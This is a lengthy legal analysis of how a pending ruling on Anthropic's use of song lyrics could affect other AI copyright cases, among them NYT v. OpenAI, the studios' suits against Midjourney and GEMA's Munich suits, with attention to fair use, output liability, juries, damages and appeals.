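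How much the decision helped other plaintiffs would depend on which fair-use factor Judge Lee weighed the copied lyrics under. Under the first factor, the purpose of the use, they would be evidence that Anthropic trained Claude partly to supply lyrics. Other plaintiffs would then need similar evidence about their own defendants, such as records of workers rewarding accurate copies. Under the fourth factor, the effect on the market, the copied lyrics would be substitutes for licensed ones. A newspaper could use that reasoning by showing that a model reproduces its articles, without proving what the developer intended.

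A ruling for the publishers would help their biggest suit against Anthropic less than one might expect. According to Anthropic, the complaint gave no example of a copied lyric, and the judge has apparently dismissed the output claim. The publishers could argue that Claude's handling of 499 lyrics shows what it could do with the rest, but Anthropic would insist on evidence about each song, and its guardrails are now stronger. BMG has a similar problem because its six examples come from 2023.

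Suppose two companies train identical models on identical lyrics in the same month, but one installs a good filter before release and the other waits until a year after release. Oddly, under this reasoning, only the company with the early filter made fair use of the lyrics in training. A plaintiff can defend that result by pointing out that under *Warhol*, judges must look at the actual use, and releasing a model that prints lyrics is a different use from releasing one that doesn't. Still, it would be simpler to punish the slower company only for its outputs, not for its training copies.

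It would also change future training very little. Developers could keep copying unlicensed work if they stopped their models from repeating it, which most already try to do. They would owe money mainly for older models.

### If dilution or lost licenses make the training unfair

A ruling that training harms the market even when outputs don't copy the works would be far more serious for developers than one based on copied outputs, because output filters can't prevent that harm. Lee could accept market dilution as a harm without accepting lost licensing fees, or the reverse, and each theory would help different plaintiffs.

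If Lee accepted the dilution theory, the labels suing Suno would have an even better case than the music publishers. For the publishers, she would have had to trace a loss from Claude's text to a song that someone made with it, and then to a streaming service. The labels could leave out the middle step because Suno produces the song itself. Chhabria would also have another judge's support before the Entrepreneur Media trial. Romance and thriller writers could use the theory too, but they would need evidence about book sales in place of the royalty pool.

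They would also have to show that training on copyrighted works caused the flood. A ruling about lyrics might be hard to reuse on this point, because a judge could believe that Claude would write poor songs without modern lyrics and still doubt that Llama needs a particular publisher's magazine articles to write business advice.

If Lee relied on lost licensing fees, her ruling would help a wider range of plaintiffs. They would only have to prove that developers pay for works like theirs or probably would, not that there was a flood of competing works or any copied output. Music companies and news publishers already have licensing deals with developers. OpenAI's agreements with publishers would become evidence against it because they show that it can license text.

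That could discourage the licensing deals that make the argument possible. A developer that licensed one publisher's archive would strengthen every other publisher's claim, so it might prefer to sign no licenses and fight in court unless it could afford to license nearly every archive. Copyright owners' evidence would also improve as long as companies kept signing. A judge worried about circularity has good reason to resist this approach.

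A ruling for the music publishers would help book authors less than news publishers. Meta had found that book publishers generally didn't hold the right to license works for AI training, so buying rights to books meant dealing with thousands of authors. Lee's opinion would change fairly little in New York, where *Texaco* already requires judges to count some lost licensing fees, but it would have a larger effect in California, where Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees.

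### Lyrics, news, books, images and code

Some facts about lyrics make them unusually good for plaintiffs. They are creative, short enough for a model to memorize whole, and valuable even as plain text. Only some of this is true of other works:

- News articles report facts, which nobody owns, so the second factor is weaker for newspapers. But a model that answers questions about current events can replace a visit to a news site without copying much of any article.
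- Books are as creative as songs, but a model rarely reproduces enough of one to replace it.
- Photographs and illustrations are creative too, and an image generator's output can go straight into the market for commissioned or stock pictures.
- Code does practical work, which made copying it easier to excuse in *Google v. Oracle*. Programmers who publish code under free licenses may have no lost fees to claim, even when a company ignores their conditions.

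A ruling for Anthropic that stressed Claude's many uses would help makers of coding assistants and general chatbots, but it would do little for makers of image generators. If Lee stressed that lyrics were a tiny, accidental part of the training data, even OpenAI would have trouble using her opinion against *The New York Times*, because news archives are larger and OpenAI has paid for some of them.

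### Claims about pirated copies

A win for Anthropic on training might leave its largest risk, piracy claims, in place. The company had already won on training in *Bartz* when it agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books. The second publishers' suit and the Sony and Warner suit also include piracy claims, and Lee has kept piracy out of the case she is now deciding.

In the second suit, Lee will have to choose between her colleagues' approaches. If she follows Alsup and judges the downloading separately, a fair-use ruling on training won't excuse it. If she follows Chhabria and judges the downloading by its eventual purpose, Anthropic's win on training would greatly strengthen its defense over the pirated copies. Even then, the publishers could argue that uploading songs to strangers over BitTorrent was not part of training.

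Sony has another way around fair use in its case against Udio. Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026) reported that in April, Judge Alvin Hellerstein let Sony pursue a claim that Udio bypassed YouTube's copy protections. Courts usually treat breaking a digital lock as a separate violation from any later use of the copy. If that holds, Udio could owe Sony money even if the court rules that its training was fair use.

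If Lee instead rules against training, plaintiffs without evidence of piracy would gain strong claims against companies that collected all their training data from the open web. Those companies have so far faced less legal risk than the ones that used pirate libraries.

### Settlements and licenses

Many of these suits will end before a judge applies Lee's reasoning to them. Warner has settled with both Suno and Udio, and Universal has settled with Udio, which leaves Sony as the only major label still suing both. A company with a license no longer needs to know whether its future training on that catalog is fair use, at least until the license expires.

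Lee's ruling would affect the price of such deals even though it would not bind anyone outside the case. Suppose a music company expects to collect $100 million if it wins and puts its chances at 50 percent. Its claim is worth about $50 million before legal costs. That value falls to $30 million if a ruling for Anthropic lowers the company's chances to 30 percent, and rises to $70 million if a ruling against Anthropic raises them to 70 percent. After a ruling against Anthropic, the company will also ask for more in its next license.

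Lee's reasoning would also affect settlement prices. If she rejects the market dilution theory outright, Suno's lawyers can immediately press the labels to settle for less. If she finds only that the music publishers offered too little evidence of dilution, the labels can argue that their own evidence is different, and the price may hardly change. Settlement prices should fall least for plaintiffs with piracy claims, because they can still seek damages from a developer for the downloading.

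## What a ruling for either side would mean for output claims in other lawsuits

A developer can win on the training claims and still owe money for its model's outputs, because each output that reproduces a work is a new copy with its own purpose. Plaintiffs can also use those outputs to argue that the training was not fair use.

Suppose a local newspaper has an archive of 100,000 articles. A developer trains a chatbot on all of them, and the newspaper's tests show that the chatbot reproduces 50 almost whole. Assume each article counts as one work and a court awards the minimum of $750 per work.

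- If the judge excuses the training, the newspaper can still sue over the 50 copies. Teaching a model how English works doesn't justify handing a reader the article, so the developer needs another defense for the outputs. Without one, it owes $37,500.
- The newspaper can also use the 50 copies against the training. They suggest that the developer copied the articles partly to supply them to readers, and they can replace visits to the newspaper's website. If the judge rejects fair use for the training as a result, the award covers the whole archive and comes to $75 million.

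The second argument is worth 2,000 times as much but is harder to win. The judge would have to accept that 50 outputs make copying the other 99,950 articles unfair, and might prefer to reject fair use only for the 50.

### If Anthropic makes the copy

If Lee holds that Anthropic directly infringes when Claude prints a lyric, plaintiffs elsewhere who persuade their judges to follow her would have to prove that they own a work and that the defendant's model copied a substantial part of it. They wouldn't need to find a user who infringed or show that the company knew about the infringement. Knowledge would matter mainly for damages, since statutory damages can exceed $30,000 per work only if the infringement was willful.

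Her reasons would determine which other companies the holding affects. If she relies on Anthropic's running the computers that generate the text, OpenAI and Google are in much the same position. Meta would have a better defense for the Llama models that people download and run on their own machines. If she relies instead on Anthropic's choice of training data, plaintiffs could use her reasoning against Meta too.

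Developers would probably compare more outputs with an index of protected text before showing them to users. Statutory damages are set per work, so the same range applies whether a model reproduces a song once or a thousand times. A filter would therefore have to cover obscure songs as well as popular ones. It would also block some lawful quotations, and a developer might find it cheaper to license lyrics for display.

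Companies would also want to record which model and filter handled each request. Without those records, a company can't easily show that a copied lyric came from an old version or that its current filter would have blocked the lyric.

### If only the user makes the copy

A ruling that only the user copies would be much harder on plaintiffs. They would have to prove that real users infringed and that the company was responsible. After *Cox*, proving responsibility on a contributory claim requires showing that the company intended the infringement.

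This can be demanding, as a case about ordinary social media features shows. Eight Mile Style, which owns rights in many of Eminem's songs, sued Meta over music on its platforms. Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style LLC et al v. Meta Platforms Inc. et al* (2026) explains that the court dismissed the contributory infringement claim because the complaint didn't plausibly show that any user had infringed through Meta's tools, or that Meta had encouraged it.

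Vicarious liability requires no intent, so it would be the better claim against many AI companies. The company must profit directly from the infringement, but in the Ninth Circuit it can be enough that infringing material draws customers. The claim is therefore stronger against an image generator that attracts subscribers with famous characters than against a general chatbot that few people use for lyrics.

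Developers would review their advertising for anything that encourages copying and keep their guardrails as evidence of good intent, but they would have less reason to make the filters perfect. If their business customers became the infringers, some of the liability would still return to the developers by contract. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft promise to cover copyright claims against many of these customers, with exceptions such as for those who deliberately seek infringing copies.

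### If investigators' tests do or don't count

A songwriter can ask a chatbot for her own lyrics and collect evidence in an afternoon. She can sue with that evidence if such tests count as infringement. Otherwise, she needs a chat in which another user received her lyrics. The developer holds those chats, and she usually can't demand them until her complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. Large publishers could probably get around this problem, but many individual artists couldn't.

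Even plaintiffs with enough money get chats slowly. In the New York litigation, OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and the plaintiffs accepted. In October 2025 the company instead proposed to hand over only the conversations that a keyword search connected to the plaintiffs' works. Magistrate judge Ona Wang rejected that proposal in November because chats without copied text are also relevant to fair use, and Stein upheld her ruling, according to the National Law Review. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against regurgitation.

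Courts also differ on whether plaintiffs must disclose their failed tests. Van Keulen made the music publishers disclose how many of their prompts had failed. In June 2026, the court in the film studios' case against the image generator Midjourney refused to make the studios produce prompts whose results they had left out of the complaint. Tushnet (2026), in *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, noted that the dispute interacts with fair use. Failures are relevant because they show how often a product replaces the original. Plaintiffs who expect to rely on tests would be wise to record every attempt.

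If investigators' tests don't count, developers will want account records that show which examples came from a plaintiff's agents. They will also be tempted to delete chats sooner, which would leave plaintiffs with fewer examples from real users. Deleting chats is risky once a lawsuit is foreseeable. Under federal rules, a judge who finds that a company destroyed electronic evidence to keep it from its opponent can tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavorable to the company. A company without logs also loses its best means of proving that copying is rare, and it has the burden of proving fair use.

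### If altered lyrics are fair use

If altered or mixed lyrics were held to be fair use, plaintiffs would have to show, for each such output, that it keeps enough protected expression from a particular song and that parody or comment doesn't excuse it. Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* predicted that differences among outputs would probably force plaintiffs to litigate each alleged infringement separately, which would make class actions over outputs difficult.

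The same article quotes the attorney Randall McCarthy, who argued that people may change an AI image before they use it, and that nobody infringes "before you're done painting". The second claim is too broad, because the Ninth Circuit held in *Sega* that an intermediate copy can infringe even when the finished product doesn't. The user's later changes may still affect whether that copy is fair use.

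Developers could aim their filters at long exact matches, which are the easiest to detect, and let most rewrites through. They would also have a reason to keep the prompt with the output, because a parody defense is stronger when the user asked to mock the song than when the user asked to change a few words so that nobody notices the copying.

The effect on other plaintiffs depends on what they own. News publishers already have trouble with altered outputs, because summarizing the facts in an article doesn't infringe. Novelists have more to lose, because they invent their plots and characters. In October 2025, Stein let authors pursue a claim over ChatGPT's detailed summaries of fiction such as *A Game of Thrones*. A broad ruling by Lee in favor of rewrites would give OpenAI something to cite against that claim, though a ruling limited to parody would not.

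### *The New York Times* and OpenAI

Exhibit J of the Times's complaint contains a hundred examples of GPT-4 reproducing the newspaper's articles when prompted with their opening words. In March 2026, OpenAI asked the court for the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit and for permission to question the consultant who worked on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

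OpenAI's position is that ordinary users almost never receive such copies. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed on September 4, gives these results from the two sides' experts:

| Test | Amount tested | Copying found |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations, by OpenAI's expert | 20 million | 24 verbatim passages |
| Prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles, by OpenAI's expert | More than 68,000 outputs | None |
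| Attempts to force copying of 19 articles, by OpenAI's expert | More than 9,400 prompts | 2.3 percent of the text on average |
| Attempts to force copying, by experts for the Times, Daily News and Ziff Davis | More than 250 million prompts | Parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the articles, and under 4.4 percent of the text of each on average |

The first result works out to about one conversation in 830,000. The 20 million conversations were half a percent of OpenAI's logs, so the same rate across all the logs would mean about 4,800 verbatim passages. If each came from a different article and was long enough to infringe, the minimum damages would be $3.6 million. The minimum for training on the 10.8 million works that Rijo reports would be $8.1 billion. OpenAI disputes that each article earns a separate award, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment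 motion* (2026). But even a much smaller award for training would exceed the one for outputs.

The outputs therefore matter to the Times mostly as evidence about training, and their rarity hurts its case. OpenAI compares its results with the Google Books case, in which the plaintiffs' researchers recovered 16 percent of a book from search results and Google still won. The comparison helps OpenAI, but Google displayed scattered fragments, while an average of 4.4 percent could include a few articles that the model printed almost whole. But OpenAI says the longest verbatim passages identified in the news publishers' analyses of real chats were 29 and 43 words. Passages that short are only a small part of most articles, so a ruling by Lee about complete lyrics might not help the Times much with them.

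The news publishers say the sample is unreliable. In The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026), filed in July, they accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations or compressing them so nobody could search them. They say the deletions continued after the court ordered the company to preserve the material. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, and to find that the logs contain, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" copying. No ruling had emerged by early December. If the publishers win, OpenAI will lose its best figures, and Lee's reasoning about how copied output affects training will matter much more in New York.

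A ruling that only users do the copying would damage the Times's output claim more than any other holding, because the newspaper abandoned its contributory claim against OpenAI in June, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported. In August, Stein refused to let the Times and the Daily News add new contributory theories against Microsoft because they had not shown good cause for adding them so late, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026).

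Lee might decide who is liable for outputs before Stein does. PayAuthors notes that the news publishers' motion for summary judgment covers only training. OpenAI's September brief says any claim about a particular output would need a separate infringement analysis. Stein could use the outputs to judge the training and decide liability for them later.

His case also involves a kind of copying that Lee's doesn't. ChatGPT can search the web and use the pages it finds to write an answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, so it can copy text that the model never memorized. In October the news publishers argued that this use serves the same purpose as their articles, delivering news to readers, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). OpenAI answers that the feature extracts facts, and that more than 96 percent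 of the alleged copies were only search results with short snippets. Lee's view of training won't settle that argument, but her view of who makes a copy could matter, since the user's question starts the search and OpenAI's software selects the pages.

### The film studios and Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in Los Angeles in June 2025. Their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* concerns pictures of their characters that Midjourney produces for subscribers. Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory describes an example in which the prompt "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie" produced an image that looked like Disney's character.

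In its answer to the complaint, Midjourney says its product lets tens of millions of users, "including Plaintiffs", express themselves. The studios may well use Midjourney, but their own lawful use wouldn't excuse Midjourney for generating a picture of Chewbacca for someone else.

The studios would gain more than the Times from a holding that the company makes the copy, because their examples are whole characters and a user who types a character's name supplies none of the drawing. They would still have to prove that each character is distinctive enough for copyright to protect, which should be easy for Chewbacca. Midjourney can reject prompts that name a character, but a user can instead describe a tall, furry alien with a crossbow. Midjourney would therefore have to block pictures as well as words, and a filter for pictures is harder to build.

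They are also better prepared than the Times or the music publishers for a holding that only users copy, because they have kept their secondary liability claims. Midjourney asked for judgment against the contributory claims in July 2026, arguing that a service isn't liable just because some customers exploit it, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). The studios, including Warner Bros., which has its own suit, answered in August that Midjourney had ignored their vicarious theory and that their complaints were "replete with allegations" of intent, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026). Midjourney replied that the law requires "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement, as MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026)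 summarizes it. No ruling on this motion had emerged by early December either.

Another ruling from the same court is encouraging for the studios. In May 2026, two months after *Cox*, a judge let Disney, Universal and Warner proceed with their lawsuit against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. The judge found it plausible that Hailuo's near-perfect likenesses of their characters amounted to direct and secondary infringement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026). The judge assumed the studios' allegations were true, so the decision doesn't establish who makes the copy.

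The holding on altered lyrics could hurt the studios suing Midjourney the most. A newspaper's strongest evidence is a verbatim passage, but an image generator usually puts a character into a new picture. If Lee wrote that recombining old material is generally fair use, Midjourney could cite her for nearly every image in the case. She is more likely to limit the holding to outputs that parody or comment on a song, or that keep very little of it. An image made in response to a request for a movie screenshot would fit neither description, and the Los Angeles court would still be bound by the Ninth Circuit's decision that a mashup of *Star Trek* and Dr. Seuss was not fair use.

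### GEMA's case against OpenAI in Munich

A German court has already ruled on a dispute much like the one before Lee. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, including "Atemlos" and "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist". ChatGPT had produced the lyrics in response to simple prompts. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA.

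The court held that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o models had memorized the lyrics. It compared the songs with the outputs and concluded that texts that long and complex couldn't match by chance. It therefore considered the lyrics fixed in the models' parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and considered this a reproduction under copyright law even though the parameters store only probabilities. European law permits some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The judges thought this exception could cover copies made to assemble a training set but not lyrics that remain in the finished model.

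The court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs because OpenAI had chosen the training data and had built, trained and operated the models, while the users had typed only simple prompts. The court left open whether a more elaborate prompt could shift responsibility to the user.

The ruling on memorization goes further than a US holding about outputs would. If the model itself contains an unlawful copy, filtering the lyrics out of its responses doesn't end the infringement. The developer would have to license the songs, remove them from the model or retrain it. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup assumed that Claude contained compressed copies of books and still found the training to be fair use.

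The decision was under appeal in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), which also reports GEMA's second victory, over the music generator Suno on July 31. In the Suno case, the Munich judges also considered American law and decided that fair use didn't protect Suno's training. They distinguished *Bartz* and *Kadrey* because simple prompts made Suno reproduce songs, according to JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA-protected music*. The newspaper in the earlier example would make the same argument, using 50 outputs to challenge all of the training. But the Munich order covered only six musical works, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case*.

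Suno had blamed GEMA's own prompts for the outputs, much as Anthropic blames the publishers' agents. The judges saw Suno as the main creator because fairly simple prompts repeatedly led to copies, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *German court's AI ruling 'remarkable'*. Suno said it would consider its options, including an appeal.

Neither ruling has legal force in an American copyright case. In the OpenAI case, the Munich judges applied German statutes based on European directives. Those statutes list specific exceptions instead of a general fair-use defense, and they have no equivalent of the Ninth Circuit's volitional conduct test. The Suno judges did apply fair use, but a German court's reading of American law doesn't bind American judges. Lee could still borrow the observation that a person who types a song title contributes none of the words, though she would have to apply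 it under *VHT* and *Fox v. Dish*.

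## Whether the lyrics case goes to a jury, and what an appeal would change

German civil courts have no juries, so the Munich judges decided every part of GEMA's cases. The American music publishers asked for a jury when they sued, in Concord Music Group's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023). Under the federal rules, they can't withdraw that request unless Anthropic agrees. But a jury will hear the case only if Lee's ruling leaves facts or damages for it to decide.

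As of early December, the trial had no publicly known date. Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Continue to Dominate California IP Litigation in 2026* (2025) mentioned a possible trial in September 2026. Lee postponed both the trial and the hearing on the motions in February, after both sides agreed to a delay, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment trial gets pushed back in Concord Music v. Anthropic* (2026). She postponed the hearing again in April. Her order from that month, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Regarding Temporary Stay of Related Actions* (2026), says only that the trial date "will be revisited at a later date".

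### What judges and juries each decide

In *Google v. Oracle*, a jury in a 2012 trial before Alsup found that Google had infringed but couldn't agree on fair use. A second jury found fair use in 2016. An appeals court overturned that verdict in 2018, holding that judges make the final decision on whether a set of facts amounts to fair use. In 2021 the Supreme Court agreed with that holding but decided that Google's copying was fair. It also rejected Google's argument that overruling the jury violated the constitutional right to a jury trial.

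A judge has to accept a jury's findings of fact if the evidence reasonably supports them. If the lyrics case goes to trial on fair use, Lee could give the jurors written questions, such as whether Claude reduced visits to licensed lyrics sites. She would then use their answers to weigh the four factors herself.

Juries have more power over statutory damages. In *Feltner v. Columbia Pictures Television* (1998), the Supreme Court held that either side can insist that a jury set the amount. Elvin Feltner, a television station owner, had kept showing programs after losing the license, and a judge had ordered him to pay $8.8 million for 440 episodes. After the Supreme Court's ruling, a jury awarded $31.68 million for the same episodes.

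### Which disputes might need a jury

Both sides told Lee that she could rule without a trial because the facts they rely on are undisputed, but their accounts conflict. The publishers filed a 47-page list of 218 "undisputed facts" with their motion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Infringement on a massive scale*. They say Anthropic's records prove that it wanted Claude to answer requests for lyrics. Anthropic says it picked up the lyrics incidentally. If Lee thinks a reasonable jury could believe either account, she can't rule for either side before trial on any issue that depends on which account is true.

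A disputed fact requires a trial only if it could change the result, and that depends on the law. Lee's legal conclusions will therefore largely determine how much a jury has to do:

| Disputed fact | A jury may need to decide it if | It won't matter if |
|---|---|---|
| Why Anthropic trained on lyrics | Lee counts the company's aims as part of the purpose | She looks only at what it did with the text |
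| How often real users received lyrics | She counts copied lyrics against the training | She judges training separately |
| Whether Claude's new lyrics reduced the publishers' income | She accepts market dilution | She agrees with Alsup that lawful competition never counts |
| Whether human ratings taught these Claude models to print lyrics | She requires proof that Anthropic did more than run the system | She finds that running the computers is enough |

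The dispute about why the lyrics were in the training data is partly about whether to describe the same process as "teaching Claude language" or "teaching Claude lyrics," and that choice doesn't require a jury. But a jury might have to decide whether an employee chose a dataset because it contained lyrics.

Bibas's change of mind in *Ross* depended on much the same distinction. As Jenner & Block explains, he concluded in 2025 that the parties were really disputing how the law applied to known facts, so he didn't need a jury to decide whether Ross's training was transformative.

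The evidence about users conflicts less than it appears to in the briefs. The publishers obtained the lyrics to every song from Claude at least once, while Anthropic's expert found that Claude had not reduced interest in lyrics websites. Both can be true if Claude seldom gave ordinary users whole lyrics. A jury would be more useful for deciding how often it did, and whether those users would otherwise have visited a licensed site, than for choosing between the two findings.

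Lee may remove some disputes by excluding expert witnesses. PayAuthors notes that she had scheduled the remaining motions about experts for October 30. A judge can keep an expert's opinion from the jury if it rests on an unreliable method. If Lee excluded Anthropic's analysis of lyrics websites, the company would lose some of its most direct evidence on market harm, which it has to disprove. If she excluded one of the publishers' experts, Anthropic's evidence on market harm could go unanswered.

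Anthropic suggested in April that the publishers and BMG might disagree about who owns some of the songs. The publishers say they own or control the rights to all 499, but BMG's suit covers some of the same works. Lee asked whether she could decide the motions before settling any such disagreement. She heard them in October, so she probably thought she could. But a ruling on fair use would not determine whom Anthropic should pay for a disputed song. In *Ross*, Bibas wrote that a jury might still need to resolve a factual dispute about whether Thomson Reuters' copyrights were valid.

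### If Anthropic wins everything

There will be no trial if Lee rules for Anthropic on training, outputs and the claim about removed copyright information.

That last claim would probably fail if all the copying was fair use. Two days after his main ruling in *Kadrey*, Chhabria (2025) reasoned that a company can't intend to help an infringement when the copying it has in mind is fair use. Lee could apply the same reasoning to the notices Anthropic allegedly removed from lyrics pages.

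It would work less well if Anthropic won on outputs on the ground that only users make the copies. The users might still be infringing, and the law against removing copyright information also covers a company that helps conceal someone else's infringement. Anthropic would then have to rely on its other defenses, such as its argument that the publishers haven't identified any song whose notice it removed.

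The Ninth Circuit's September decision in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* doesn't settle this claim either, because it covered only a coding model's outputs. The programmers' separate argument about the training data is closer to the publishers' claim, but Judge Eric Miller (2026), writing for the court, held that they had forfeited it.

### If the publishers win everything they asked for

The publishers asked Lee to rule on direct infringement and fair use. Even if she agrees with them on both, several issues will remain.

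Concord Music Group wrote in a footnote to its motion that Anthropic had raised "a long list of additional affirmative defenses". The publishers considered these meritless and were trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw them. Lee would have to resolve any that remained or let the jury hear them. The publishers would also have to prove or drop the claim about removed copyright information, since their motion did not cover it.

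The jury would then decide whether Anthropic infringed willfully and how much it should pay per song. In the Ninth Circuit, a company infringes willfully if it knows it is infringing or recklessly disregards the risk. The publishers would have trouble proving this about training, because Lee called the fair-use question open in March 2025 and two judges excused training on books three months later. The lyrics in Claude's outputs put Anthropic at greater risk, given what its chief executive said about them in his deposition. Even so, a jury might believe the company was trying to stop such outputs and sometimes failed.

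Lee, not the jury, would decide whether to bar Anthropic from training on the lyrics again. Music Business Worldwide reports that she refused a preliminary order in 2025 because money could compensate for any harm. Publishers who sell training licenses may face the same objection even if they win, since the price of a license suggests how much money would compensate them.

### If the ruling is split, or both motions fail

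Lee could excuse the training but still hold Anthropic liable for the copied lyrics. That would simplify the trial but might not reduce the damages, because the publishers can collect only one award per song either way. If she accepted the investigators' tests as proof of infringement, all 499 songs could remain in the case. If the evidence proved infringement of only 50 songs, the award would be between $37,500 and $7.5 million.

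She could also reject the fair-use defense for training and leave the claim over outputs for trial. The publishers might then drop it, since it would add little to the award.

If Lee denies both motions, a jury may have to hear almost the whole case. She could still shorten the trial by treating some facts as established, such as that Anthropic copied a given list of songs. The parties could also agree to let her decide the whole case without a jury.

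*Ross* shows that sending fair use to a jury doesn't guarantee a trial on it. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*, Bibas denied both sides' motions in September 2023 but postponed the trial two days before it was due to start and invited new motions. In 2025 he found infringement for only about a tenth of the 21,787 headnotes in dispute and wrote that the others "must go to trial", according to the ABA Journal.

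### What the songs are worth

Congress gave juries a wide range for statutory damages and no formula for choosing a figure within it. The top of the range is 200 times the bottom. The following table applies several rates to both of the publishers' suits, assuming that every work qualifies:

| Rate per work | 499 songs | 20,517 works |
|---|---|---|
| $750, the usual minimum | $374,250 | $15.4 million |
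| $3,000, as in the *Bartz* settlement | $1.5 million | $61.6 million |
| $30,000, the maximum without willfulness | $15.0 million | $616 million |
| $72,000, as the *Feltner* jury awarded | $35.9 million | $1.48 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for willful infringement | $74.9 million | $3.08 billion |

The claim about removed copyright information could add to the damages. Congress set damages for that claim at $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, so one violation for each of the 499 songs would add $1.2 million to $12.5 million. Lee could also order the losing side to pay the winner's legal fees, which after three years of litigation could easily exceed an award near the minimum.

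The maximum damages for the 499 songs are only 0.02 percent of Anthropic's February valuation. Lee's ruling matters to the company's finances mainly because her reasoning could also apply to the second publishers' suit and the other music cases.

The publishers may also value the precedent more than the money. If they won on infringement and fair use, they could try to avoid a damages trial by accepting the minimum of $750 a song. Record companies did this in *BMG Music v. Gonzalez* (2005), against a woman who had downloaded songs illegally. The Seventh Circuit upheld a $22,500 award for 30 songs, made without a trial, because the companies had asked for only the minimum. Lee isn't bound by that decision, but if she followed it, the publishers could collect $374,250 and defend their victory in the Ninth Circuit years earlier than they could after a trial. They would give up the chance of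 a large verdict, though, and such a verdict might help them more in negotiations over the second suit.

### How the prospect of a jury affects settlement

Suppose Lee rules for the publishers and leaves only damages for trial. Every extra $1,000 the jury awards per song would cost Anthropic $499,000, plus another $20.5 million if the parties used the same rate to settle the second suit. So Anthropic might reasonably pay more to avoid a verdict on these 499 songs than the verdict would cost.

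Lawyers on both sides of the second suit would treat the jury's figure as evidence of what other jurors might do, though it wouldn't bind anyone in that case. In her April order, Lee asked whether the second suit could proceed on a sample of representative works while the others waited. She also refused Anthropic's request to freeze that suit indefinitely, because a long delay would probably slow down resolving the cases overall.

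A jury trial is also risky for the publishers. An award of $750 a song would undercut their demand for over $3 billion in the second suit. Jurors might also sympathize with a company that had installed filters and could point to two rulings that training was fair. Both sides have more reason to settle when the verdict is hard to predict.

If Lee denies both motions, the outcome will be less certain, because jurors' findings could affect whether Anthropic owes anything. If Anthropic wins completely, the publishers would have little to bargain with except an appeal. They would probably settle for less, though Anthropic might still pay something to avoid the risk of the Ninth Circuit reversing the ruling.

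If Anthropic loses, it would have a reason to settle before there is a final judgment, because after that other music companies could try to hold it to the loss in their own lawsuits. Other judges could still read Lee's opinion after a settlement unless she agreed to withdraw it.

### Four routes to the Ninth Circuit

An appeal ordinarily follows a final judgment, which resolves every claim in the case. The Ninth Circuit enforced that rule on August 10, 2026, when it held that it had no jurisdiction over an early appeal by Meta. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) explains that Meta must wait for its social media case to finish in the trial court before appealing a ruling about Section 230, the law that protects websites from many claims over what users post.

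Lee could instead enter a partial final judgment on a claim that she has completely resolved, if she finds no good reason to delay the appeal. She could do this if Anthropic won on infringement and only the claim about removed copyright information remained. If the publishers won but a jury still had to set the damages, she couldn't, because the Supreme Court held in *Liberty Mutual v. Wetzel* (1976) that a ruling on liability isn't final while the remedy is undecided. It's also doubtful that she could enter a partial judgment on only training or only outputs, since both belong to the same count of direct infringement and depend on much of the same evidence.

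An early appeal by permission is more flexible but harder to get. Lee would have to certify that her order involves a controlling question of law, that there is substantial ground for disagreement about the answer, and that an immediate appeal may end the case sooner. The Ninth Circuit could still refuse to hear the appeal.

*Ross* reached the Third Circuit this way. At the parties' request, Bibas certified the questions of whether the Westlaw material was original and whether Ross had made fair use of it (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*). The appeals court answered both before any trial on the remaining headnotes.

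*Doe v. GitHub* reached the Ninth Circuit by permission too. Judge Jon Tigar of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California certified the question of whether the ban on removing copyright information applies only to identical copies. He called it a purely legal question about what a statute means. Fair use is harder to certify because it depends on the evidence in each case, but Lee could certify a narrower question, such as whether lawful competition can count as market harm. The disagreement between Alsup and Chhabria would make the second condition easy to satisfy.

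But both of those judges refused early appeals in their own cases. Alsup worried that Anthropic would use an incomplete record to seek a "sweeping rule", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Denied Bid to Delay Groundbreaking AI Copyright Trial*. Chhabria warned the *Kadrey* authors that the Ninth Circuit seldom allows such appeals, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World.

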